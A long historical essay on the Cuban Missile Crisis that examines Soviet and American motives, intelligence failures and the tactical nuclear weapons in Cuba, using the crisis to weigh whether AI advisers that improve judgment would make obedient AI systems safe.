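# The Cuban Missile Crisis as Evidence: Ignorance, Conflicting Interests and the Case for AI Advisers

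## What happened in October 1962, and what question is it evidence for?

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles the Soviets had secretly shipped to Cuba. Historians commonly regard it as the closest the Cold War came to nuclear war. President John F. Kennedy, a Democrat in his second year in office, led the United States. Nikita Khrushchev, the premier and head of the Communist Party, led the Soviet Union. Fidel Castro had governed Cuba, ninety miles from Florida, since his revolutionaries took power in 1959.

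In April 1961 the United States tried to overthrow Castro by backing a landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. The landing failed, and Washington then began a covert campaign against his government called Operation Mongoose. In July 1962 Khrushchev and Castro secretly agreed to base Soviet missiles in Cuba, a deployment the Soviets codenamed Operation Anadyr. The missiles were meant to deter another invasion, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, a short account by the State Department's Office of the Historian, though historians argue over how much other motives mattered to Khrushchev.

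On 14 October an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed launch sites for R-12 and R-14 missiles, which could reach American cities. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and convened a group of advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. They debated in secret for most of a week. Prologue Magazine's *Forty Years Ago* (2002) lists options ranging from doing nothing, through diplomacy and a naval blockade, to air strikes and invasion. Meanwhile, Kennedy kept up his campaign appearances for the coming congressional elections. On 18 October he received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who assured him that the weapons in Cuba were "by no means offensive".

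Kennedy revealed the missiles on television on 22 October and announced a naval "quarantine" of weapons shipments to Cuba. He avoided the word "blockade" because a blockade legally implied a state of war. Khrushchev called the measure an act of aggression, but some Soviet ships turned back. American forces went to DEFCON 2, the second-highest level of military alert.

The danger peaked on Saturday 27 October. Khrushchev had written the day before to suggest that he would remove the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. A second letter, on the 27th, also demanded that the United States withdraw its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. The same day a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy resisted pressure for immediate military action, as the JFK Library recounts, and that night he offered the pledge not to invade, along with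 a private assurance about the Jupiters. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would remove the missiles from Cuba.

Those are the famous thirteen days, but the quarantine lasted until 20 November. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, counts 59 days in *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), from the arrival of the first Soviet warheads on 4 October to the departure of the last on 1 December.

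### Ignorance or conflict

Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted a nuclear war, yet both ran a serious risk of one. Two broad explanations are possible.

On the first view, disasters come from people who know too little or reason badly. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the historian Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly* (2021), attributes the follies of 1962 to the inability of Washington and Moscow to read each other correctly. On the second view, disasters come from people who want incompatible things. An actor's interests are what it wants, as distinct from what it believes, and two actors' interests conflict when one can gain only if the other loses. If conflicting interests were the trouble in 1962, more facts would have helped less, and might only have shown each side how much it stood to lose.

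When American, Soviet and Cuban veterans of the crisis met in Moscow in January 1989, they disagreed about why Khrushchev had sent the missiles. The Soviets called the event the Caribbean Crisis and the Cubans called it the October Crisis. The Los Angeles Times' *Participants Meet in Moscow* describes how delegates pressed Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, about a newly declassified memorandum on Mongoose. General Maxwell Taylor had written in March 1962 that "final success" in overthrowing Castro's government "will require decisive U.S. military intervention". The Soviet and Cuban delegations maintained that Khrushchev had sent the missiles to prevent such an attack. The Americans thought this was a cover for his wish to put their country under direct nuclear threat.

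McNamara denied that Kennedy had ever intended to invade Cuba before the missiles arrived. But he conceded that a Cuban or a Soviet would have seen considerable evidence of such an intention, and he saw great danger in "misunderstanding among nations". According to the University of New Hampshire's UNH Magazine, he later concluded that empathy with the enemy matters more than anything else in preventing nuclear war.

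His argument covers only part of the case. If he was right about the invasion, Havana and Moscow held a false belief, and the truth might have calmed them if they could have trusted it. But Washington really was trying to bring down Castro's government, and Castro understood that correctly. Even with perfect empathy on both sides, the two governments would still have disagreed about whether he should stay in power.

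How to prevent another such crisis depends on what caused this one. In 1963 the two governments set up the "Hotline", a direct link between the White House and the Kremlin, so that leaders could reach each other quickly in an emergency. This is a sensible remedy for misunderstanding, but it helps much less when two governments fully understand each other and want opposite things.

### Why the answer matters for obedient AI

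The same division applies to a proposal in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. The proposal is to make AI systems obedient, meaning that they reliably do what their principal (the person or body instructing them) tells them to do, however unwise the instruction. An obedient system would not pursue goals of its own, but the results would still depend on its principal. Such a system would have helped Khrushchev hide missiles in Cuba, or helped Kennedy's generals plan the air strike.

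So an obedient system is only as safe as its principal's judgment and aims allow. The proposal is to pair obedience with judgment-improving AI, meaning AI that helps its principal see facts, test reasoning and foresee consequences before acting. Better advice would clearly help with poor judgment, but it is doubtful that it would help with bad aims, because a principal who means to take something from a neighbour may just get a better plan for taking it.

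Many of the things people want are means to something else. Khrushchev did not want missiles in Cuba for their own sake, and if an adviser had convinced him that they would make Cuba less safe, he might have stopped wanting them there. Advice can therefore change aims that rest on beliefs. It is much less able to change the ends those aims serve, such as Castro's survival or American dominance in the Caribbean. How much the crisis supports the proposal depends on how much of the danger advice could have reduced, so we need some way of sorting the dangers.

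### A test with four questions

For each danger in the crisis, we can ask what would have removed it. The same question applies to an everyday danger, such as a head-on collision between two cars approaching a one-lane bridge from opposite ends at night.

| Source of the danger | What to ask | At the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Missing fact | Would the danger have vanished if the decision-maker had known something true? | The warning sign has fallen over. A driver who knew that the bridge had one lane would have stopped. |
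| (b) Faulty inference | Would it have vanished with better reasoning from facts already known? | The driver has read the sign and seen the headlights, but misjudges how near they are. |
| (c) Conflicting interests | Would it have vanished only if someone had wanted something different? | Both drivers see and judge everything correctly. Both are late, and each keeps rolling to make the other brake. |
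| (d) Loss of control | Would it have vanished only with tighter control of subordinates, allies or machines? | The driver decides to give way, and the brakes fail. |

Kennedy described the last kind on 27 October when he remarked that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word". The National Security Archive (2022) quotes the line in its account of that day's accidents.

The word "only" in (c) and (d) matters because almost every danger of 1962 would have disappeared if the United States and the Soviet Union had not been rivals. Without that word, a question about aims would include almost every danger and would not help tell them apart. Category (c) covers dangers that would have remained even if both leaders had been well informed, reasoned soundly and firmly controlled their forces.

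Even so, a danger can fall under several categories. If the bridge is foggy and both drivers are late, clearing the fog may not prevent a crash, since each may still race for the bridge once he sees the other. Preventing it could take both knowledge of the other driver and a change of aim. Other dangers can be prevented in either of two ways. The driver who misjudges the headlights would be safe if he judged better, or if the other driver telephoned to say how near he was. The shares of the crisis due to ignorance and to conflict can therefore add up to more than 100 percent.

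An episode from Operation Anadyr shows how quickly this happens with real events. According to Bunk's *Blundering on the Brink*, an extract from an article by the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, the Soviet commander Sergei Biryuzov visited Cuba and told Khrushchev that palm trees would hide the missiles. In July 1962 General Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division, flew over the sites and saw that Biryuzov was wrong. The trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered a sixteenth of the ground. He and other officers told their superiors at once, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev, who still believed the operation would stay secret until the missiles were in place.

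That looks like a missing fact, so it probably fits best under (a). It could also fit under (b), because Biryuzov was an artilleryman who knew little about missiles, and Khrushchev didn't need an expert to tell him that American spy planes took good photographs. His own forces had shot one down over the Soviet Union in 1960. It even partly fits (d), because a warning from within Khrushchev's own army never reached him, although nobody disobeyed an order. Had he received it, he might have called the operation off, or he might have looked for better camouflage.

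### How the evidence grew

To apply the test, a historian has to know what each leader knew, wanted and ordered on a particular day. For about twenty-five years the public had very little of this information, and most of it came from one side.

Members of Kennedy's own circle wrote the first full accounts. Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter, and Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide and historian, both published long books by 1965. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, drafted the memoir *Thirteen Days* with his own run for the presidency in mind. Sorensen edited it heavily, and it appeared in 1969, after Robert Kennedy's assassination. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a survey of six decades of writing on the crisis, writes that these books portrayed a heroic president who made the aggressive Soviets back down. A reader who trusted them would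 blame the crisis almost entirely on conflicting interests and see firmness as the solution. Khrushchev's memoirs came next and gave the first glimpse of Soviet internal politics, though Morgan finds them self-serving too.

Kennedy had secretly recorded many of his White House meetings, and transcripts emerged slowly from the 1980s until the supposedly final batch in 2004. In the recordings in the Miller Center's *JFK and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force criticises the idea of a blockade on 19 October, and the ExComm weighs a trade of the Jupiters on 27 October. Such material is among the best evidence for (a) and (b), because it shows what the advisers knew and how they reasoned from it before anyone knew how the crisis would end. Its one weakness is that Kennedy, unlike almost everyone else in the room, knew he was being recorded. Historians have no record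 as full for the Kremlin. The closest is an aide's shorthand notes of leadership meetings.

The researchers James Blight and Janet Lang added a third kind of source, called critical oral history. They brought former decision-makers together with scholars and documents from the time, so that the participants' memories could be checked against the record. Kennedy's surviving advisers met in Florida in 1987, and three Soviets joined a second meeting later that year. Further conferences followed in Moscow in 1989 and then in Antigua and Havana, the last of them in 2002. The most surprising disclosure came in Havana in 1992, when General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the planners of Operation Anadyr, revealed that the Soviet force had brought tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms meant for the battlefield. American policymakers had not known this for thirty years. American historians had not known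 it either, so they could not have listed the warheads among the facts that policymakers lacked.

Veterans are not neutral witnesses to their own motives, however. McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, began to revise the heroic version in public in the early 1980s. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Annals of Blinksmanship*, they were alarmed by what they saw as President Reagan's embrace of brinkmanship, the practice of deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side gives way first. As a former secretary of defense, McNamara also had an obvious reason to prefer "misunderstanding" to the charge that he helped to plan an overthrow, and Cuban officials had just as good a reason to press the charge.

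The latest large addition to the record came in May 2022, three months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when the Russian defence ministry declassified a set of papers from 1962. The Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, has put more than 30 of them online in English. They cover the composition of the Soviet force, its instructions for meeting foreign ships, and the report to Khrushchev on the shooting down of Anderson's plane. Many deal with routine matters, such as a ration of 25 cigarettes a day. Others describe equipment failing in the tropical climate, with blown fuses, corrosion and generator blackouts, while Moscow took no action until August. Radchenko and Zubok, who drew on these files, call the deployment "a remarkably poorly thought-through gamble whose success depended on improbably good luck".

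This is strong evidence of ignorance and poor planning in the Soviet military. It is weaker evidence about Khrushchev's aims, because a supply officer was unlikely to mention them in a complaint and the ministry decided which papers to release. Radchenko and Zubok expect tightening political control in Russia to reverse the recent progress in declassification.

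## Why did Khrushchev send the missiles, and why did neither side foresee the other's reaction?

To understand Khrushchev's aims, historians depend on an aide's notes of Soviet leadership meetings and on what Khrushchev told other communist leaders after the crisis. They have offered three main explanations. He may have wanted to protect Castro from an American invasion, to narrow the American lead in nuclear weapons, or to gain leverage over Berlin, a city deep inside communist East Germany where American, British and French troops held the western half.

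### What Khrushchev wanted

The earliest record is a page of notes from 21 May 1962, translated as the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 32* (1962). The Presidium, the small group that ran the Soviet Communist Party, was discussing how to help Cuba "remain firm", and an aide took down Khrushchev's answer in clipped phrases. Khrushchev proposed signing a joint defence treaty with Castro and secretly installing nuclear missiles on the island, under Soviet command, before declaring them. He added: "This will be an offensive policy."

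So Khrushchev presented the missiles as help for Cuba at the outset, before he had anything to excuse. He was still doing so on 22 October, at a meeting of the leadership before Kennedy's television address. Radchenko and Zubok (2023), who read the minutes, report that he told his colleagues the whole operation was meant to deter an American attack on Cuba.

Khrushchev gave a longer explanation to the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný at the Kremlin on 30 October, two days after agreeing to withdraw. "Our main aim was to save Cuba," he said, according to the *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962). He claimed that the missiles had little military importance, since the Soviet Union could hit the United States from elsewhere, and that they had served their purpose by getting Kennedy to promise not to invade. This account should be discounted somewhat,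 because Khrushchev had just retreated in full view of the communist world and it suited him to describe his goal as the one thing he had publicly gained.

But Khrushchev's fear for Cuba had a basis. Radchenko and Zubok write that by May 1962 he had concluded that the Bay of Pigs was only a trial run. Operation Mongoose, which Kennedy had authorised in November 1961, was sending agents and saboteurs to the island, and Washington did not wind it down as Soviet arms began to arrive. In *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal post-mortem written that November, the CIA officer Richard Lehman (1962) reports that the actions that followed Kennedy's meeting of 23 August on the Soviet shipments included a new plan for Mongoose. The CIA was also to see whether it could lift restrictions on clandestine operations from the American naval base at Guantánamo.

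None of this amounted to a decision to invade. Khrushchev also told Novotný about an American exercise in which 20,000 marines were to practise overthrowing a dictator called "Ortsac", Castro spelled backwards. But he described it as part of the run-up to Kennedy's speech in October, so it cannot explain his choice in May to send the missiles.

The defence of Cuba also does not explain the size of the deployment. The Soviet military's proposal of 24 May, described by Radchenko and Zubok, called for 60 ballistic missiles (36 R-12s and 24 R-14s) and some 44,000 troops. If the aim was only to deter an invasion, a published treaty, which Khrushchev had put first on his own list, and a few thousand Soviet soldiers might have been enough, since any American landing would then have meant killing Russians.

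Long-range missiles in Cuba would also have helped offset the American nuclear advantage. In 1962 the United States had many times more nuclear warheads than the Soviet Union, and far more missiles and bombers that could reach its rival's territory. R-12s and R-14s on Soviet soil could strike Europe but not America, while from Cuba, as Khrushchev remarked to Novotný, they could have reached Washington and New York. In September, before they knew the missiles were there, CIA analysts wrote that Soviet planners might want such weapons in Cuba to supplement the small number of intercontinental missiles in the Soviet Union. Given this military value, Khrushchev's line about "little military importance" is the least believable part of his talk with Novotný.

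He also had the Jupiters in mind. On 22 October, by Radchenko and Zubok's account, he complained that the United States had surrounded his country with missile bases and saw no reason why the Soviet Union should not do the same. Because he had put up with American missiles nearby, he expected Kennedy to put up with his.

The evidence that Khrushchev sent the missiles because of Berlin is thinner. He had a motive, since he had tried and failed to push the Western allies out of the city in 1959 and again in 1961, as The Moscow Times' *How JFK Beat Khrushchev in Cuban Missile Crisis* recounts. On 22 October the Soviet leaders took up Cuba and Berlin under a single agenda heading, according to the CPSU Central Committee's *Protocol No. 60* (1962). But the notes of 21 May do not mention Berlin in connection with the missiles. Khrushchev told Novotný that he had talked about Berlin that autumn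 to make the Americans uneasy and delay an attack on Cuba. Lehman, on the American side, similarly wrote that Khrushchev appeared to have been laying a diplomatic smokescreen. A finished missile base would have strengthened Khrushchev's position on Berlin, and he may well have looked forward to that, but there is little sign that it was why he sent the missiles.

Defending Cuba and evening the nuclear balance are hard to separate as motives, because the missiles could protect Cuba only by threatening the United States. Radchenko and Zubok put more weight on Khrushchev's feelings than on strategy. In their account, he resented American assertiveness in Europe, feared that losing Cuba would humiliate him, and worried that China would use such a defeat to challenge his leadership of world communism. His boast to Novotný that the outcome had refuted the Chinese supports the last point. His son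 Sergei, writing in American Heritage's *The Cuban Missile Crisis as seen from the Kremlin*, compared Cuba to West Berlin. Each was a small allied territory within easy reach of the enemy, and a superpower that failed to defend it would not be believed anywhere else.

### What Kennedy and Castro stood to lose

Kennedy also had to consider West Berlin, where Western troops could not have held out for long against a Soviet attack. The city's safety rested largely on the belief that an American president would keep his word. In a White House statement on 4 September, reproduced in JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*, he confirmed that the Soviets had supplied Cuba with anti-aircraft missiles with a range of 25 miles. He treated these as defensive, but warned that the gravest issues would arise if offensive missiles appeared. If he then ignored missiles that could hit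 Washington, allies and enemies would have reason to doubt his other promises.

Kennedy also faced congressional elections on 6 November. Lehman thought that the officials who met at the White House in September must have been "acutely aware" that Cuba could damage the administration more than any other campaign issue. Senator Kenneth Keating, a New York Republican, was already charging that there were Soviet missile sites on the island.

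Soviet leaders noticed the elections but disagreed about what they meant. Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, told the Presidium on 22 October that Kennedy's coming speech was apparently a "pre-election stunt". Two days later Khrushchev told W. E. Knox, a visiting American businessman, that he was reluctant to believe that. Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, relayed Knox's account in *Memorandum from Hilsman to Rusk, October 26*. According to Hilsman, Khrushchev blamed the American reaction on hysteria and Kennedy's youth, and was confident that Eisenhower would have acted differently. Neither Malinovsky nor Khrushchev seems to have considered that Kennedy had made a public threat and now felt bound by it.

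Castro's government and possibly his life were at stake, but he did more than accept Soviet protection. Radchenko and Zubok report that he welcomed the missiles as Cuba's contribution to the socialist camp's struggle with the United States. He also required that no launch area take up more than about 450 hectares or force more than eight families to move. The Soviet missile commander later complained that these limits had crowded the equipment together.

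On the night of 26 October, expecting an American attack within days, Castro wrote to Khrushchev. He argued that if the Americans invaded in order to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union must never let them be the first to use nuclear weapons. Khrushchev described the letter to Novotný as a proposal to start an atomic war. He said it had left the leadership "completely aghast" and that Cuba would be the first to vanish. When Castro later objected that an American promise was worthless, Khrushchev agreed that the Americans could not be trusted, but said that arguing this way would lead nowhere.

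Better information would not have reconciled these aims, so this part of the danger belongs under (c), conflicting interests. But the conflict does not explain why Khrushchev pursued his aims by smuggling missiles across the Atlantic.

### The warnings Khrushchev set aside

Khrushchev was counting on the missiles staying hidden until they were ready to fire, and on Kennedy accepting them once he found out. The American Scholar, reviewing Plokhy's book, calls the operation "critically dependent" on presenting Kennedy with an accomplished fact. But if Khrushchev had been sure that Kennedy would tolerate missiles in Cuba, he could have announced them openly, as the Americans had done with the Jupiters. He seems to have believed that Kennedy would stop the missiles if he learned of them early but would accept them once they were ready.

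Anastas Mikoyan, the first deputy premier, doubted the plan from the first day. According to HistoryNet's review of Plokhy, he told the meeting of 21 May that the Americans would easily detect the launchers because Cuba's thin palm cover could not hide them. He expected the Americans to bomb the sites, probably killing Soviet soldiers, and asked what Moscow would do then. Over the next few days he warned of "dangerous or even catastrophic consequences". Khrushchev finally told him, "Let's not talk about it anymore," and said they would ask Castro and then decide.

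The Soviet leaders approved the plan before anyone asked Castro. Khrushchev wrote "agree" at the top of the military's proposal of 24 May, and 15 other senior figures signed below. Radchenko and Zubok think he wanted the signatures so that nobody could disown the operation if it failed.

Marshal Biryuzov reached Cuba on 29 May, posing as an agricultural engineer named Petrov. The Presidium had instructed him and Malinovsky to make the calculations and look at sites, but the leadership had already committed itself, and a discouraging report would have been unwelcome. Biryuzov reported that the missiles could be hidden among the palm trees, and so did Sharaf Rashidov, the party official who nominally led the delegation. According to *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Mikoyan was surprised and thought the marshal a fool. General Gribkov, who helped to plan the operation, later said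 that only someone with no military experience could have reached that conclusion.

Another warning came in June, when Khrushchev met his commanders again. General Aleksei Dementyev, the senior Soviet military adviser in Cuba, began to explain that the missiles could not be hidden from U-2s. Radchenko and Zubok write that Malinovsky kicked him under the table to make him stop.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The surviving notes of 21 May contain only Khrushchev's remarks, not Mikoyan's objection. Khrushchev says in his memoir that he discussed the idea several times with the leadership, but he doesn't say what anyone else thought of it. Garthoff, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, credits important new details about the decision to Mikoyan's son Sergo, who had an obvious interest in his father's reputation. But the officers who went to Cuba in July recorded the same problem, so the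 general point doesn't depend on family memory.

The fullest account of the search for launch sites is Statsenko (1962), *Report of Major-General Igor Demyanovich Statsenko*, which describes four helicopter surveys of the areas that Moscow had chosen. The ground was rugged, vegetation was poor, the roads could not carry missiles without heavy excavation, and armed opponents of Castro were active in the central region. Statsenko's teams inspected 151 areas covering 900 square kilometres to find ten launch areas, and the three he considered most suitable were not approved. General Issa Pliev, who commanded the Soviet force in Cuba, twice asked Moscow for permission to move missile sites, and Radchenko and Zubok found that the General Staff refused both times. Some of the alternative sites were rejected because they lay under international air routes, which was a fair objection, but others were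 rejected only because they did not match the original directive.

Statsenko's other criticisms were just as basic. The soil was too wet for dugouts, so the troops lived in tents, which became "one of the main telltale signs" of their positions. Cuba's electricity ran on a different frequency from Soviet equipment. The planners had not accounted for the storm season. Radchenko and Zubok add that the camouflage nets were coloured for Russian foliage and stood out against the sunburnt Cuban countryside.

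On the roads, by contrast, the Soviets and Cubans were careful. They moved missiles only between midnight and five in the morning. Cuban police staged car accidents to close the routes, and decoy convoys set off along false routes about an hour before the real ones. The Soviet crews wore Cuban uniforms and gave orders in memorised Spanish. These measures hid the missiles quite well from people on the ground but did little to hide them from aerial cameras.

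The missiles also had to stay hidden for a long time. According to Statsenko, his first regiment was ready for combat on 20 October and all 24 R-12 launchers were ready a week later. The R-14 regiments were due to finish between November and New Year. Khrushchev was therefore counting on the Americans not getting a clear photograph for several months, even though he knew their planes could fly over Cuba.

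Khrushchev's deputy, Mikoyan, warned him in May that the missiles could not be hidden, two months before Statsenko's flights. Statsenko's own warning about the palm trees apparently never reached Khrushchev, but Khrushchev already had the essential fact and gave it too little weight, which puts most of the error under (b), faulty inference. He later told Novotný that keeping the missiles secret was "obviously impossible in Cuba," a conclusion Mikoyan had reached without hindsight.

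### How American analysts ruled the missiles out

The Americans also made a wrong forecast. On 19 September the heads of the American intelligence agencies approved Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE) 85-3-62, *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a joint judgment written for the president and his senior officials. None of the agencies dissented.

The analysts thought the main purpose of the build-up was to strengthen Castro's government against what Cubans and Soviets "conceive to be a danger" of American overthrow, which was close to what Khrushchev had told the Presidium. They reasoned that an offensive base might defeat this purpose by provoking an American invasion, and that the Soviets evidently knew this. They granted that medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba would bring considerable military advantage. But the Soviets had never stationed such weapons outside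 their own territory, even in Eastern Europe, and doing so would show a far greater willingness to take risks than before. The analysts thought a submarine base more likely than missiles.

The analysts expected the Kremlin to see the danger that Mikoyan had seen, and to act on it. They were right about Khrushchev's motive and right that missiles would provoke a dangerous reaction, but they wrongly assumed that Khrushchev would make the same forecast.

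The analysts also had no direct evidence against this reasoning. The first medium-range missiles had landed ten days earlier, and no report from anyone who had seen them had yet reached Washington. The analysts had also learned to distrust such reports. Lehman counted 211 reports of missiles or related activity in the CIA's files from before 1962, all of them false or mistaken. From August, the agency's analysts could not publish anything about missile bases until photo interpreters had checked it. Anti-aircraft missiles were now arriving too, and untrained witnesses had trouble telling them from offensive ones.

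Still, Lehman found that the analysts had misjudged some of the evidence they had in September. They had in mind Moscow's slow arms deliveries to Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, although they already had good evidence that the shipments to Cuba were moving much faster. They also underestimated the likelihood that Soviet crews were manning the new equipment. The Indonesian case had changed too, because in August, as Indonesia prepared to fight the Dutch over western New Guinea, Soviet crews had taken submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. Khrushchev had just shown he was willing to risk a clash with an American ally for a fairly modest gain. A good analyst could have used this to doubt that past Soviet caution was a safe guide to Cuba, though it would hardly have proved that missiles were on their way.

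John McCone, the director of the CIA, did doubt it. On 10 August he raised the possibility of medium-range missiles, noting that the Soviets could justify them by pointing to the American missiles in Italy and Turkey. He briefed Kennedy on the build-up later that month. Then he left for the French Riviera and argued with his agency by cable for most of September.

On 29 August a U-2 photographed at least seven sites for SA-2s, anti-aircraft missiles that could reach a U-2. The analysts thought the missiles were there to defend Cuba, but McCone was doubtful. He cabled on 10 September, "Difficult for me to rationalize extensive costly defenses." He suggested that the Soviets wanted to keep American planes away while they installed something offensive, perhaps medium-range missiles. On 20 September, after reading the estimate's conclusions, he wrote that a missile base would give the Soviets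 a valuable bargaining position in other parts of the world, so they might take unexpected risks to get one.

McCone had the same photographs as everyone else, so his success came from better reasoning, but he wasn't right about everything. Three days before his cable of 10 September, his guess was short-range portable missiles. He and the senior officials who discussed the danger also expected the offensive weapons to come only after the anti-aircraft defences were finished. This was a sensible order of events, and it suggested that there was still time. But the Soviets landed the first R-12s on 9 September, before the defences were finished, and on 4 October McCone was still arguing that the anti-aircraft missiles were almost certainly not working.

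### Five weeks without photographs

The estimate did less harm than its reputation suggests. Lehman found no evidence that anyone had used it to argue against flights over Cuba. The decision that kept U-2s away from the missile sites came nine days before the estimate, at a White House meeting on 10 September.

On 30 August a U-2 strayed over the Soviet island of Sakhalin, and Moscow protested. On 8 September another was lost over China. When the CIA then proposed two long flights to cover the parts of Cuba it had not photographed in the previous two weeks, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, objected because he feared another incident. The group settled on four shorter flights, two of them over international waters, with routes that avoided known SA-2 sites. Lehman found no record that anyone at the meeting mentioned medium-range missiles.

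As a result, no U-2 photographed western Cuba between 29 August and 14 October. U-2s last photographed the central region, where the Soviets were building their other launch sites, on 5 September. Bad weather then stretched a programme of a few days to nearly four weeks. The target areas were too cloudy on 20 of the 26 days from 12 September to 7 October. The tropical storms that Statsenko blamed for delaying his engineers also hid their work from the air.

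The first useful reports came from observers in Cuba. One in Havana reported seeing a convoy carrying long canvas-covered objects on 12 September, and when questioned, he picked out something that looked like an R-12. Another saw a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal, in the west, on 17 September. The second sighting fits Statsenko's shipping list well, but the first is hard to reconcile with it, because the earliest missiles listed as reaching a port near Havana landed at Mariel on 16 September. CIA analysts connected the two reports around 27 September, and by 3 October they had marked the San Cristóbal area as a suspected missile site and asked for photographs.

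Most of the CIA's Cuba analysts lacked clearance for the U-2 programme, so they did not know that the planned flights avoided the west of the island. The agency heads feared that a leak would limit the president's options, so nothing about offensive weapons could appear in the regular intelligence publications without their approval. The officials who approved flights probably first heard of San Cristóbal on 9 October, and clouds then delayed the U-2 flight until the 14th.

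Lehman estimated that, without the ban on publication, Kennedy might have learned of suspicious activity slightly more than a week sooner. A flight over San Cristóbal could not have found missile equipment before about 17 September, so the gap in coverage delayed discovery by at most four weeks, and bad weather would have caused some of that delay anyway. Finding the missiles even two weeks sooner might have mattered, because none of them was ready to fire in early October. Lehman's account needs some care, because he was writing for McCone about McCone's own agency and admitted in a covering note that he had tried "to write around the President's role". But he had no obvious reason to invent the bad weather or the meeting of 10 September.

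Washington's failures delayed the discovery, but they did not cause the deployment. A correct estimate on 19 September would have come after the first missiles had reached Cuba. Kennedy's warning of 4 September was also too late, because Khrushchev had already committed thousands of men and dozens of ships. To prevent the crisis, a clear American warning or an adviser Khrushchev would listen to would have had to change his mind in May or June.

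If Khrushchev had listened to Mikoyan, the two governments would probably have kept quarrelling over Castro, but Khrushchev could have signed a public treaty, sent troops openly, or demanded the removal of the Jupiters before he had missiles of his own to trade for them. Each option carried risks, and an open announcement might have brought on a confrontation sooner. But none involved Kennedy discovering secret, half-built missiles three weeks before an election, with a public warning to live up to.

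## What did Washington not know about the nuclear weapons in Cuba, and would knowing have made war less likely?

Besides the long-range missiles, the Soviet force in Cuba had about a hundred smaller nuclear weapons for fighting off an invasion. Kennedy never learned for certain that they were there, even as his generals were preparing to invade. If he had ordered the invasion, American troops might have faced a nuclear attack. This looks like the clearest case in the crisis of a danger that came from missing information. But some American officials suspected that the weapons were there, and their suspicion changed very little.

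### What the Soviets shipped

On 1 December 1962 the Soviet cargo ship Arkhangelsk left Mariel, Cuba, for the Russian Arctic. According to Soviet military records published in English by the National Security Archive (2013), it carried 98 tactical nuclear warheads. Eighty were for FKR cruise missiles, 12 were for Luna rockets, and six were bombs for IL-28 light bombers. Four warheads for submarine torpedoes and 24 for R-14 missiles had already returned to the Soviet Union, and the 36 for the R-12s had probably left Cuba in early November. That makes 162, the total McNamara gave in Arms Control Today's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002).

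| Weapon | Nuclear warheads sent | What the Americans knew in 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| R-12 missiles | 36 | They found 33 of the 42 missiles but no warheads. |
| R-14 missiles | 24 | They found launch sites. The missiles never arrived. |
| FKR cruise missiles | 80 | They mistook the missiles for a conventional type. |
| Luna rockets | 12 | They photographed a launcher on 25 October but found no warheads. |
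| IL-28 bombers | 6 | They found the aircraft but no bombs. |
| Submarine torpedoes | 4 | They tracked the submarines but did not know about the warheads. |

A Luna was an unguided rocket fired from a tracked vehicle at targets up to 25 miles away. Its nuclear warhead had the force of about 2,000 tons of TNT, or two kilotons, and was most effective against massed troops. The FKR had a range of about 110 miles and a warhead of 5 to 12 kilotons, the largest close to the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviets sent FKRs to defend the beaches and to attack the American naval base at Guantánamo. Some stood only 15 miles from the base, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

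The FKRs were part of the operation from the start, as the General Staff's plan of 24 May provided for 16 launchers with five nuclear warheads each. Khrushchev added the Lunas and the bombs on 7 September, three days after Kennedy warned publicly against offensive missiles. He also turned down a proposal to send 18 short-range ballistic missiles. The historian David Coleman's *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* (2007) dates the FKR warheads to the September decision, but the May plan already lists them.

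The warheads came in two shipments, the first on the Indigirka, which arrived on 4 October. The Aleksandrovsk followed on 25 October, by the National Security Archive's dating, with the R-14 warheads and 44 of the 80 FKR warheads. Soviet crews left the R-14 warheads on board but unloaded the FKR warheads on the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October. More than half of the warheads for the FKR, the most numerous tactical weapon, therefore came ashore while Kennedy and Khrushchev were trying to end the crisis.

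### What the Americans found and what they assumed

American intelligence undercounted the Soviet troops. Officials said publicly that the number had peaked at around 17,000, and analysts later raised the estimate to 22,000. The real figure was almost 43,000, an important fact for anyone planning a landing.

The warheads were small and well guarded, and the Soviets could hide them in a bunker or a cave. Michael Dobbs, who wrote a history of the crisis, later examined the reconnaissance photographs and established that American analysts never located the storage bunkers. But according to Coleman, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, repeatedly told policymakers that they had no proof either way and that the only prudent course was to assume that warheads had arrived.

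McNamara remembered this differently. He told the 2002 Havana conference that on 27 October the CIA did not believe the warheads had been delivered, and expected the first to arrive on a ship due in a few days. Coleman relies on intelligence papers of 19 and 28 October 1962, which deserve more weight than a forty-year-old memory, but McNamara may well have been recalling a view he heard at the time.

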